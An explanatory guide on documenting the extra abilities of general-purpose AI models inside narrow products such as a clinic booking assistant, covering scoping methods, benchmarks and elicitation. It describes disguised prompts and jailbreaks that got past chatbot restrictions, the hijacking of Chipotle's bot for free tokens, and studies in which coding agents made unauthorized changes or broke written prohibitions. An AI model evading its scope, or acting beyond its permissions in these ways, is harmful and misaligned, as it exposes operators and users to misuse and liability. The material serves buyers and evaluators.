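# Documenting the Extra Abilities of General AI Models Bought for Narrow Jobs

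## What does the buyer of a narrow AI product receive?

Many software products that do a single job, such as booking appointments, tracking parcels or answering shoppers' questions, run on a general-purpose model, which is an AI model that learned from a broad body of data and can do many kinds of task. The model that confirms a dental appointment can usually also translate a contract, write a computer program or explain the side effects of a medicine. A product that offers such a model for one stated job is a narrow deployment. Its buyer receives the model's other abilities as well as the job they paid for.

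Sales material seldom lists what a model can do beyond the job it was bought for, so a buyer who wants an account of these abilities may have to write one. This account, called a capability record, describes the abilities, how the buyer tested them, and what limits are in place.

### How a vendor builds the product

A narrow deployment involves three parties. The developer trains the model, the vendor builds a product around it and sells it, and the buyer uses the product. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, a retailer that rents a model and builds its own shopping assistant is both vendor and buyer.

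Suppose a clinic buys an appointment assistant of an ordinary design. Patients write to it on the clinic's website, and it can read the calendar, make bookings and send text messages.

Suppose a patient types a request to move Thursday's appointment to next week. The vendor's software puts a system prompt in front of the request and sends both to the model. The system prompt contains the vendor's standing instructions, which here might be to book, move and cancel appointments for this clinic and politely decline everything else. The software also includes a list of available tools, with a short description of each. The model processes all of this and produces text, which can include a request to use a tool, for example to look up free slots from Monday to Friday. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so the software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs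 the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply for the patient.

This surrounding software, called the scaffold, lets a model plan, call tools, keep notes and try again. It can also set the inference budget, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model may read and produce on one task.

Some vendors also fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For the clinic's assistant, these might be a few thousand booking conversations. Vendors can use both fine-tuning and the system prompt for scoping, which means making a model answer requests within its job and refuse the rest. A scoped model may well still have the abilities needed to answer the requests it refuses.

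| Layer | Who usually controls it | In the clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | A general-purpose model that the vendor rents |
| Fine-tuning | Vendor or developer | Extra training on booking conversations, if any |
| System prompt | Vendor, with some fields for the buyer | The vendor's instructions, plus opening hours that the clinic fills in |
| Scaffold | Vendor | The software that runs the model, calls the tools and filters replies |
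| Tools and access | Vendor builds them, buyer grants the access | Which calendars the assistant can read, and which numbers it can text |

The buyer has most of its control in the bottom row. There the clinic can practise least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job needs. For example, the assistant needs to see which slots are free, but not the doctors' notes on why each patient is coming. In the rows above, the clinic depends on the vendor, and the vendor depends on the developer, who can replace the model with a newer one.

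### What the model can do, what the product allows and what happens unasked

The clinic's model can probably explain whether two common medicines interact. Whether a patient can get that explanation from the appointment assistant depends on the system prompt, the filters and how hard the patient tries, so it is a fact about the product rather than the model. The assistant may also give medical advice when nobody asks for it. For example, a patient might write that they need an early slot because their chest hurts on the stairs, and the assistant might confirm the booking and add an unrequested diagnosis that the cause is probably a strained muscle.

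A buyer who confuses the product with the model will draw wrong conclusions. If the assistant declines a question about medicines, the clinic has learned something about the product's limits but very little about the model's abilities. Conversely, a model may be able to write a convincing letter to a health insurer, but an assistant that can only text patients cannot send it. Behavior that nobody asked for may also come from something other than the model. In February 2026 Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began to talk to customers about its "mother". Woolworths said the likely cause was scripting that people had added to make Olive more personable, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), an article from a customer-service trade site.

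A latent capability is something a model can do but does not show in ordinary use or simple testing. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test result and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. If the clinic's model solves two problems out of ten in a quick trial and seven after a specialist has worked on it for a week, the gap is five problems.

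An off-label capability is an ability of the model that falls outside the job the buyer bought the product to do. It need not be latent. For example, a booking assistant might write a computer program the first time someone asks. A latent capability can also be part of the job. The clinic's assistant might be able to arrange five appointments that depend on one another if the vendor gave it room to keep notes.

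The word "off-label" comes from medicine. A regulator approves a drug for the conditions listed on its label, but doctors may often prescribe it off-label, for other conditions. The comparison is useful because it separates what a drug does from what a regulator has approved it to do. It is imperfect because an approved drug has at least one use that its maker tested in trials, while a general-purpose model has no single tested use from which to depart. Its developer may have tested it on mathematics, programming and hundreds of other things without ever trying it on a clinic's calendar, so the "label" of a narrow deployment may be no more than the vendor's description of the job. A patient also needs a doctor to prescribe a drug off-label, whereas anyone can try to get an off-label answer from a chatbot on a public website.

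### Pepper and the Gap chatbot

Customers were getting company chatbots to give such answers well before the current generation of models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that the delivery firm DPD's support bot wrote a poem about its own uselessness in January 2024. Two later cases are more informative for a buyer because they show who controlled what.

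The restaurant chain Chipotle launched its ordering bot, Pepper, on Facebook Messenger in the summer of 2020. In March 2026, a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket, showed Pepper answering coding questions. CX Foundation covered the post on March 24 and wrote that Chipotle had already fixed the problem. The same article lists Docket among the firms whose products test customer-service bots, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the example.

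Chipotle then denied that there had been anything to fix. Its communications manager, Sally Evans, told the trade publication CIO.com that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". She did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use. CIO.com's article, *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), treats the Chipotle example as unconfirmed because the person who seemed to have posted it first never replied to messages. CIO.com did reproduce the misuse of Amazon's customer-service bot, which users had shown writing code for the Fibonacci sequence and giving a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

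Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes what happened next in June. A developer named Maksim Soltan worked out how Chipotle's chat window exchanged messages with Pepper and used the connection to get model output for free. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, built that connection into OpenCode, an open-source coding program, and released it as ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle quickly changed its product so outside programs could no longer use it this way.

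The June events are hard to reconcile with the April denial, because a coding tool that runs on Pepper works only if Pepper can code. However, the evidence rests largely on what the two developers said and published, and a company might block an unauthorized program even if its bot couldn't code. Pepper very probably did write code, but the March screenshot remains unproven.

It is less clear what software Pepper ran on. Gizmodo identifies it as Amelia, a conversation system from IPsoft. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the notes to Dezendorf's project, which describe it as "not Claude, not GPT". But a bot that picks from prepared replies cannot write new Python programs on request. If Pepper wrote them, the product included some generative model by 2026, whatever it was called. Chipotle's spokesperson may have believed the denial and not known what the company's own bot ran on, which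 would fit all the accounts. No outsider has established this, but a buyer of a finished product could easily end up in that position.

The Gap case is better documented. Gap Inc. (2025) announced a set of AI shopping tools on November 25, 2025. Soon afterwards, a user got the chatbot on Gap.com to answer questions about sex toys, intimacy products and Nazi Germany, which it was supposed to avoid. Kevin McLaughlin and Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that Sierra, the startup whose software powered the chatbot, had apologized to Gap "earlier this month". Their article is undated, but a rival vendor, Rezolve Ai (2025), wrote in a press release on December 18 that the article had appeared that week, so the apology came in December.

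According to Sierra, as reported in EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, a "bad actor" tried to jailbreak the bots of more than a dozen of its clients (to talk the models out of their restrictions). Sierra says its detection system stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where the guardrails (the checks that keep a bot to permitted subjects) had been "inadvertently misconfigured". If this account is right, a faulty setting was the difference between the Gap bot and the others, which withstood the same attack. Sierra has since corrected the setting, but the headlines about the incident named Gap.

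Users can sometimes get a chatbot to answer questions outside its narrow job without attacking it. One of the two reporters at The Information asked plain questions of the chatbots of two other software companies. The chatbot from Glean, which sells AI search, recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20, then responded to requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. The chatbot from AutoRabit, whose products help programmers manage their code, advised first-time users of psilocybin mushrooms to take a smaller dose. Two chatbots are too few to show how common such answers are.

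### Why a buyer should care

Business writers complain most often about cost, because many companies pay for a model by the token. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO.com that a normal support question takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a standard programming exercise takes more than 2,000. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the magazine that if 5 to 8 percent of conversations are off-purpose or unusually complex, they can account for a quarter or more of what a company spends on running the model.

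Kale's figures support this. Of 1,000 conversations, 950 ordinary ones at 250 tokens each use 237,500 tokens, and 50 stray ones at 2,000 each use 100,000, or about 30 percent of the total. However, both sets of figures are estimates, and a count as low as 250 almost certainly excludes the system prompt, which the model processes with every question, so the true ratio of stray to ordinary tokens is probably lower.

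Stray conversations can make up a large share of a bill and still cost little. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, those 50 cost one dollar. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), an opinion column in Computerworld, argues for tolerating such requests because they may be rare and the remedies can do more harm than the misuse. For example, a strict cap on tokens would block a restaurant customer who pastes in the long list of dietary needs for a party of twelve and asks which dishes suit everyone, even though a good answer might win that customer's loyalty. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner likewise told CIO.com that most large organizations either pay a flat rate or run their models themselves. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would use a company's support bot when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale replied that free accounts soon run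 into limits and that support bots often have none.

For a clinic with a few hundred conversations a month, the columnist is right about the money. The argument is weaker when programs, rather than curious people, send the requests. Emily Sands, head of data and AI at the payments company Stripe, told Fortune (2026) that thieves of AI computing can run up huge bills because they consume tokens "at machine speed". Sands was describing AI startups, whose free trials attract people who resell the computing. A support bot is a less obvious target. Even with ChipotlAI Max in circulation, Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs.

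A chatbot answer that costs little to generate can still create an expensive liability. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that was no longer available, and in the small claims case that followed, the airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Not every such promise is binding. A Chevrolet dealership whose bot "sold" a car for $1 in December 2023 did not honour the deal. CX Foundation, which describes both cases, regards a bot that strays from its job as a minor embarrassment unless it touches prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. By that standard, Pepper's Python code was a minor embarrassment. The clinic's assistant is riskier, because it handles personal data in every booking and its most likely off-label answers are medical. The Air Canada bot made its mistake on a question within its job, and an assistant that also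 discusses medicines and insurance exposes its owner to mistakes on more subjects.

Security is another reason. In *Wild Chatbots*, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues examined 20 plugins that add a chatbot to a website and found serious vulnerabilities in 8 of them, which more than 1,500 websites use. Such flaws are in the vendor's software, but what an intruder can do with them depends partly on the model behind it. St-Maurice made the same point about bots that hand out code, saying that an attacker who gets some will ask "what else are they willing to do for me?" In the clinic, an intruder might be able to use the model to write persuasive messages and the texting tool to send them to patients.

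Misuse can come from customers or from staff. Dezendorf's project page gave step-by-step instructions for using the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia the way ChipotlAI Max used Pepper. A buyer can't count on the law to discourage this. The attorney Joseph DeMarco told Gizmodo that no hacking was involved and compared the misuse to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. Lev-Aritz thought that Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, but that damages would be hard to quantify and that Dezendorf's open invitation to copy the method carried the greater legal risk.

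Staff misuse is harder to notice and usually well meant. A receptionist at the clinic pastes a referral letter into the assistant and asks for a summary for the doctor. The summary is good, so by the end of the month all the front-desk staff are doing the same. Patients' medical histories are now passing through a product that the clinic reviewed only for handling names and times.

Finally, some rules apply to how a model is used rather than to the model itself. Medical-device law can cover software meant to diagnose patients or rank them by urgency, but generally doesn't cover software that only books appointments. The same general-purpose model can run both. If the front desk starts asking the assistant which callers the doctor should see first, that use may be regulated, even though the clinic has bought nothing new.

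## Does telling or training a model to do one job remove its other abilities?

A clinic might not want its front desk to ask the assistant which patients are urgent, so it could ask the vendor to restrict the assistant to bookings. Nearly all the ways the vendor could do this hide the model's other abilities without removing them.

Whether a vendor has hidden or removed an ability depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. If the weights can still produce a medical opinion but an instruction, a filter or a trained habit of refusing blocks it, the vendor has hidden the ability. If no prompt or setting could get a medical opinion out of the weights, and the model would have to learn medicine again, the vendor has removed it. A hidden ability can come back when a patient rephrases a question or when someone gets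 a setting wrong, as Sierra says happened with Gap's chatbot, while a removed ability comes back only if somebody retrains or replaces the model.

From the outside the two look the same. Either way, the patient reads that the assistant can only help with appointments.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest method is to write the limits into the system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. It tested 20 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper, a travel booking bot and a medical scheduler much like the clinic's. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, rules against manipulation, a stock reply for anything outside the job and some sample answers.

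Lei and colleagues gave each assistant 50 questions that belonged to its job and 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to law. They also gave it a disguised version of each off-topic question, in which another language model had kept the underlying question but changed the wording and setting to look like part of the assistant's work. They ran the tests in English, Chinese and Hindi; the figures here are for English.

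Their score combines two percentages. *A* is the share of on-topic questions that the assistant accepts, and *R* is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

Qwen-3 235B, a large Chinese model, accepted 99.05 percent of on-topic questions. It refused 99.32 percent of plain off-topic questions and 28.70 percent of disguised ones. *R* is therefore (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01, and the score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77. An ordinary average would give 81.53. The harmonic mean falls further below the ordinary average when the two numbers are far apart, and it is zero if either number is zero, so an assistant can't score well by answering everything or refusing everything.

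| Model | On-topic accepted (%) | Plain off-topic refused (%) | Disguised off-topic refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
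| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |

A single score leaves out details a buyer would want to know. Mistral 24B scores slightly higher than Qwen-3 235B, but it refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. Those refusals would probably hurt a clinic more than an occasional off-topic response, such as a poem.

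The last five models in the table are commercial ones sold in 2025, and the best of them refused disguised requests far more reliably than almost any open-weight model. The smaller ones did worse, and a vendor of a cheap booking assistant has a reason to choose a small one. Even a high score does not guarantee refusal. Lei and colleagues used a further disguise, which they did not publish, to get both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a coding question that the system prompt ruled out. There seems to be no comparable public test of the commercial models of late 2026. They may well refuse more reliably, but a vendor who says so should have figures to support the claim.

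How often a model refuses questions depends a good deal on the wording of its system prompt. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18 percent of plain off-topic questions when given only the opening paragraph of its instructions, and 71 percent when given all eight paragraphs. For Mistral 24B, the longer prompt raised refusals of disguised off-topic questions from 7 to 77 percent but cut acceptance of on-topic questions from 91 to 72 percent.

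A reminder can help too. After each user message, Lei and colleagues added an instruction to set the message aside, return to the system prompt and decide whether to answer. Llama-3.3 70B then refused 85 percent of disguised questions, up from 4 percent, and still accepted 98 percent of on-topic ones. But the same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43 percent of on-topic questions, so a vendor can't assume that a fix for one model suits another.

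More reasoning does not reliably help either. When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen-3 32B, its refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from 97 to 38 percent. But the separately trained reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B refused 93 percent of disguised questions, compared with 24 percent for the ordinary version.

Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others later in the conversation. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions when they came first, but only 53 percent when they followed a disguised one it had answered. A tester who opens a new chat for every question would miss this.

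When the models did answer, they were mostly right. Llama-3.3 70B correctly answered 83.5 percent of a set of exam questions in their original form and 71.3 percent when they were disguised as banking work. The model still had the knowledge, but the disguise itself lowered its accuracy somewhat. A buyer who tests a model with disguised questions will therefore tend to underestimate what it can do.

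These prompts told models which subjects to avoid. A vendor could also try telling a model how little it knows. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called RoleCapBench, which has 1,568 four-option exam questions divided equally among four levels: elementary, intermediate, high school and A-level (the British school-leaving exam). The researchers told three small open-weight models to be one of six people, from a kindergarten student to a university teacher, and measured their accuracy on questions above that person's level.

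A simple role prompt, such as "You are a kindergarten student", made very little difference to accuracy. On questions above the role's level, accuracy was 0.84 for Gemma-4-E4B, 0.90 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.81 for OLMo-3-7B-Think, where guessing would give about 0.25. With no role, the models' accuracy on the whole set of questions was 0.89, 0.92 and 0.86. The prompt did change the models' manner, and another AI model that rated how well their reasoning sounded like the assigned person gave averages of 1.2 to 1.5 out of 2.

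Giving the models explicit permission to say "I don't know" to questions beyond their role had a larger effect on two of them. Accuracy on those questions fell to 0.37 for Gemma and 0.43 for Qwen, but stayed at 0.80 for OLMo. Gemma's accuracy on questions within its role also fell, from 0.91 to 0.79. When the researchers wrote the opening of OLMo's reply for it, as a reminder of its role, its accuracy on questions beyond the role fell to 0.25, but its accuracy within the role fell from 0.88 to 0.51.

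These lower scores don't show that the models lost any abilities, because the weights didn't change and the same models had answered the same questions under a shorter prompt. So a wrong answer from the clinic's assistant, like a refusal, doesn't prove that the underlying model lacks the ability.

Instructions can control what a model does more effectively than what it talks about. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) covers Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which edit files and run commands for programmers. Out of 128 tasks each, Claude Code made unauthorized changes in 13, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When the request also stated what the product was allowed to change, none of the three made unauthorized changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state also rose, from 34 to 99 percent for Codex and from 25 to 94 percent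 for Claude Code. Vague requests may have caused many of the original errors.

Putting such limits into formal language may add little. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents that had security-testing goals and written prohibitions, for example against creating a new account. How often the agents broke the prohibitions did not differ significantly between a casual message and a formal document. An instruction is probably least reliable when a forbidden step becomes the easiest way to finish the task. An appointment assistant pressed to find a slot on a full day is a mild example. The vendor can also withhold the tools needed for the forbidden step, which works whether or not the model follows instructions.

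### Filters around the model

A vendor can put a separate program between the patient and the model to check whether each message belongs to the job. When a message doesn't, the program sends the patient a stock refusal instead of the model's answer. Some of these filters read only the text of the message. Others read the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing the message, because these carry a lot of information about the message's subject.

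In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) built a filter of the latter type, called a probe. They averaged the language model's internal state within each of its successive layers, joined the averages and trained a small classifier on the result to accept or reject requests. The probe rejected more than 90 percent of off-topic requests of kinds not included in its training. In one of two tests, however, it also rejected 19 percent of the requests that belonged to the job.

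Training that probe requires examples of unwanted requests. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, detected off-topic messages without such examples. They used sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of them recognizable as concepts. For each message, they discarded the features in each layer that are active on almost any text and kept the ten strongest of the rest. They then counted how often each feature followed each feature in the layer before, across many on-topic texts. They classified a new message as off-topic if, based on those counts, its sequence of features through the layers was improbable.

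Following features from one layer to the next provides information that a single layer lacks. In a simple version of the method, a randomly chosen off-topic text looked more unusual than a randomly chosen on-topic one 84 percent of the time when the researchers compared layers one by one, and 92 percent when they followed features between layers. But on a dataset with 150 narrow kinds of request, performance with the smaller of two test models dropped sharply, which Shaheen and Mendelson attribute to features too coarse to tell such requests apart. This is a problem for a clinic, because "My chest hurts, can I come in earlier?" and "My chest hurts, is it serious?" are about almost the same thing.

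Operators can also use a model's internal state to make it refuse more often. In activation steering, they add a fixed quantity to that state while the model runs. Lei and colleagues calculated this quantity by giving a model the same questions under its normal system prompt and under an inverted one, which told it to reject its own job and accept everything else, and then taking the difference in internal state. For their medical scheduler, built on the small model Ministral 8B, steering raised refusals of disguised questions from 0 to 39 percent but lowered acceptance of on-topic questions from 77 to 65 percent. With Phi-4, refusals rose from 57 to 73 percent and acceptance did not change. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies the idea to models that take images as well as text, and reports a better balance between right and wrong refusals than the methods it compares against.

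All these internal methods require access to the model's computations. A vendor that rents a closed model over the internet normally sees only the text going in and out, so it must rely on a text filter or on whatever the developer provides.

Filters and steering don't change a model's weights, so a model can keep abilities that its users can't access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's two top models are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which may fully answer a request that Fable's safeguards block.

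With the first pair, released in June 2026, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered some requests sent to Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists these as certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic said the safeguards took effect in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

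False alarms of this kind can make a model look weaker than it is. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that draws on Anthropic's own results, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The post attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. In July, according to the post, users had complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, when its weights were the same and a filter was passing the hardest tasks to the weaker model. A buyer who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the model itself was less capable.

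### Training the model to refuse

Fine-tuning does change the weights. The trainer trains the model on requests it should answer, paired with good answers, and requests it should decline, paired with refusals. In 2024, Yunis and colleagues compared this method with others on models that were small even then and are now old. The comparison is still useful because it shows what happens with requests that nobody thought to include in the training.

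The table shows their results for Mistral-7B in two jobs. The first job was language tasks, such as summarizing articles and judging whether a film review is positive, and the second was math problems and working out what a described program would produce. For each job, the researchers trained the model to decline the other job's tasks, then tested it on requests that belonged to neither, such as answering biology questions or writing a recipe. All the trained versions also ran with the system prompt.

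| Method | New off-topic requests refused, language job | New off-topic requests refused, math job | On-topic requests wrongly refused (language / math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 42% | 28% | 10% / 16% |
| Fine-tuning to refuse | 28% | 52% | 1% / 0% |
| Circuit breakers | 79% | 96% | 10% / 16% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 54% | 64% | 7% / 26% |
| Separate probe | 91% | 93% | 19% / 4% |

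After fine-tuning, the model refused at least 95 percent of requests like those it had been trained to refuse. It was much less reliable on new kinds of request, and in the language job it did worse on them than a model given only the system prompt. The results improved a lot when the training included a wider variety of unwanted requests. A clinic whose vendor has fine-tuned its assistant should therefore ask what kinds of request the model was trained to refuse. If the examples were all about sports and politics, the training may have done little to stop the model from giving medical advice.

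Fine-tuning a model to refuse off-topic questions can also make it refuse fewer of them. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 examples covering ten assistants. Half were on-topic questions with normal answers, and half were off-topic questions with refusals. After training, Qwen-3 4B accepted nearly every question. Its refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from 60 to 3 percent, and its overall score fell from 50.92 to 8.89. Gemma-3 27B became better at refusing disguised questions but much worse at refusing plain ones. A vendor's claim that its model is "trained for scheduling" is therefore not evidence of tighter limits.

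Yunis and colleagues also found that after ordinary fine-tuning, the model's internal state differed from the original model's only toward the end of the prompt, shortly before the reply starts. The model therefore processed most of an off-topic request much as it had before training, as we would expect if training had taught it to refuse such requests but left the underlying ability intact.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 to block dangerous requests, train the model to change its internal state on those requests. Call the original state *r* and the state after training *r′*. For a request that the model should answer, the training penalty is the squared distance between them, ‖*r′* − *r*‖², which keeps the state close to where it was. For an unwanted request, the penalty is max(0, cos(*r*, *r′*)). The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction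 and 0 when they are at right angles, so the training turns the new state away from the old one. The model then has nothing sensible to continue from, and its answer becomes incoherent.

In the 2024 tests, circuit breakers handled new kinds of request and adversarial prompts better than fine-tuning did. But they were much harder to get right, since small differences in the number of training steps could change the results drastically. Yunis and colleagues recommended the simpler methods except where examples of unwanted requests lack variety.

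Circuit breakers come closer to removing abilities than anything else in the table, but they don't fully remove them. The internal change was much smaller for kinds of request that the training had not covered. Yunis and colleagues, like Lei and colleagues, also trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Anyone with the files can recover the original model by taking the additions out.

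### Unlearning and small specialized models

Unlearning is further training that aims to delete knowledge from a model's weights. The trainer typically raises the model's error on text about an unwanted subject while trying to keep its performance on everything else steady. Unlearning makes the most sense for a small, well-defined target, such as the details of one dangerous procedure.

The vendor of an appointment assistant would instead have to delete nearly everything and keep a little, and what it needs to keep overlaps with what it wants to delete. A patient might write, "My knee has been worse since I started the new tablets, can I come in sooner than the 14th?" To handle that well, the model has to recognize that the patient is in pain, that the tablets are not a booking matter and that an earlier date would be better, so a model with no grasp of medicine would do the job worse. The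 vendor would also find it hard to confirm that unlearning had worked, since a model that fails every test question may still recover the knowledge after some fine-tuning.

A developer can instead avoid putting the other abilities in by training a model on text from one field from the start, if there is enough of it. Yunis and colleagues note this option and cite models for scientific text, finance and computer code. But any model that can hold a conversation with patients must learn ordinary language, which covers many subjects, and a booking company's own records are unlikely to be enough to teach it.

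A small model isn't necessarily a narrow one. The two smallest models in RoleCapBench can run on modest hardware, yet without a role they correctly answered about nine in ten exam questions, which went up to A-level physics and economics. Small models can also be worse at keeping to a job. Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model that Lei and colleagues tested, refused 37 percent of plain off-topic questions and 2 percent of disguised ones. If a vendor says its assistant uses "a small model for scheduling", the clinic should ask whether the vendor trained a small model from scratch or fine-tuned a small general-purpose one. Fine-tuning is far more common and leaves the clinic with most of the same questions.

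Some products can do only one job. A program that sorts each message into one of five categories (book, move, cancel, ask about opening hours, pass to a human) and then sends a prepared reply can't explain a drug interaction. Such programs are cheap and easy to test, but they cope badly with messages like "my knee has been worse since I started the new tablets", which is why vendors moved to general-purpose models.

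### What "it only books appointments" can mean

A vendor who writes this on its website may be describing what the product is for. In that case, the sentence is true of almost any appointment assistant and gives no information about the model inside it.

The vendor may mean that the assistant declines other requests. The clinic can then ask how often it does so and how the vendor tested this, including how many off-topic requests it tried, whether any were disguised or came late in a conversation, how many ordinary booking requests the assistant wrongly refused, and which version of which model the vendor used. If the vendor answers that "our system prompt forbids it," the clinic still has little idea how well the prompt works, because the models tested ranged from refusing almost everything off-topic to refusing almost nothing.

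Or the vendor may mean that the only actions the assistant can take are reading the calendar, writing bookings and sending texts. This can be true even if the model will discuss any subject.

A vendor can correctly say that its product has no other abilities only if the product uses fixed replies or a model trained on very little besides bookings. Such a vendor should be able to explain how the product was built that way. If the vendor rents a general-purpose model, the clinic should assume that the model can still do whatever it could do before the vendor added its limits. Those limits are specific to one combination of model and settings. A system prompt that keeps one model to its job may do little to restrict its replacement, and a probe that reads a model's internal state needs retraining when the developer replaces that model.

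## How do evaluators bring out abilities a model does not show by default?

Typing one question into the chat window is a poor way to find out what the clinic's model can do beyond bookings. A capable model can fail because the request was vague, it lacked a tool or it was trained to refuse. Evaluators, who test models for developers, governments and research groups, try to remove these obstacles. Some of their methods only involve typing to the model, while others require the developer's help.

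### One booking problem and several ways to ask it

Suppose a patient needs a fasting blood test, a scan and a review with the doctor, all in one week. Fasting tests must start before 10:00. The scan must be at least two days after the blood test, and the review must be on a later day than the scan. The calendar has these gaps:

| Visit | Free slots |
|---|---|
| Blood test | Monday 11:00, Tuesday 9:00, Wednesday 9:30 |
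| Scan | Wednesday 14:00, Thursday 10:00, Friday 9:00 |
| Review | Thursday 15:00, Friday 11:00 |

The only plan that works is Tuesday at 9:00, Thursday at 10:00 and Friday at 11:00. The best models of late 2026 would almost certainly find it on the first try. A small, cheap model might not, and the replies described here are invented to show how such a model might answer.

A patient might ask the assistant to fit in all the visits next week. The model takes the first free slot of each kind, which gives Monday 11:00, Wednesday 14:00 and Thursday 15:00. That plan breaks the fasting rule, but nobody mentioned the rule, so the mistake is weak evidence about the model's ability to plan.

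The easiest way to bring out an ability that a model does not show by default is to give clear instructions. The evaluator writes out the rules, lists the slots and asks for one complete plan. This helps because a language model produces text that fits its input, and many replies fit a vague request, including advice to phone the front desk. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends rewording tasks to remove ambiguity and changing their layout to suit the model.

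The evaluator can also put worked examples before the question, such as two other patients' weeks with correct plans. From these the model can pick up the form of the answer and the habit of checking every rule, which are harder to convey by description. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes months of testing at a UK government institute. Some models responded particularly well to examples, while others were more sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The researchers therefore tune their methods for each model.

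Another method is to ask for step-by-step reasoning. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next. Writing out the steps therefore gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. Here it might write that Monday's blood test is too late in the morning, that a Wednesday test pushes the scan to Friday, and that there is no review after Friday. That leaves Tuesday for the blood test and, by the same reasoning, Thursday for the scan.

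Many current models reason like this before they answer, even when no one asks them to. Codesota (2025), a website about AI benchmarks, cites a Wharton business school study in which asking such models to reason this way improved their results by only about 3 percent. With these models, evaluators get more from the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

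### Tools, repeated attempts and larger budgets

If the model can run Python, it can write a short program that tries all 18 combinations of slots and keeps the ones that satisfy the rules, instead of reasoning through the week. Tools help most where language models are unreliable, as in long calculations, or where they lack information, such as today's calendar. A result obtained with tools describes the model and its tools together. A clinic whose assistant can't run programs should not expect the same performance, but an intruder or employee who connects the same model to a Python interpreter could get it.

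A scaffold can make the model check and correct its work. In the booking problem, the software could test each proposed plan against the rules, report any broken rule to the model and prompt it for another plan. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists scaffolds in which several copies of a model criticize one another's answers or debate them. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen did their testing at AISI.

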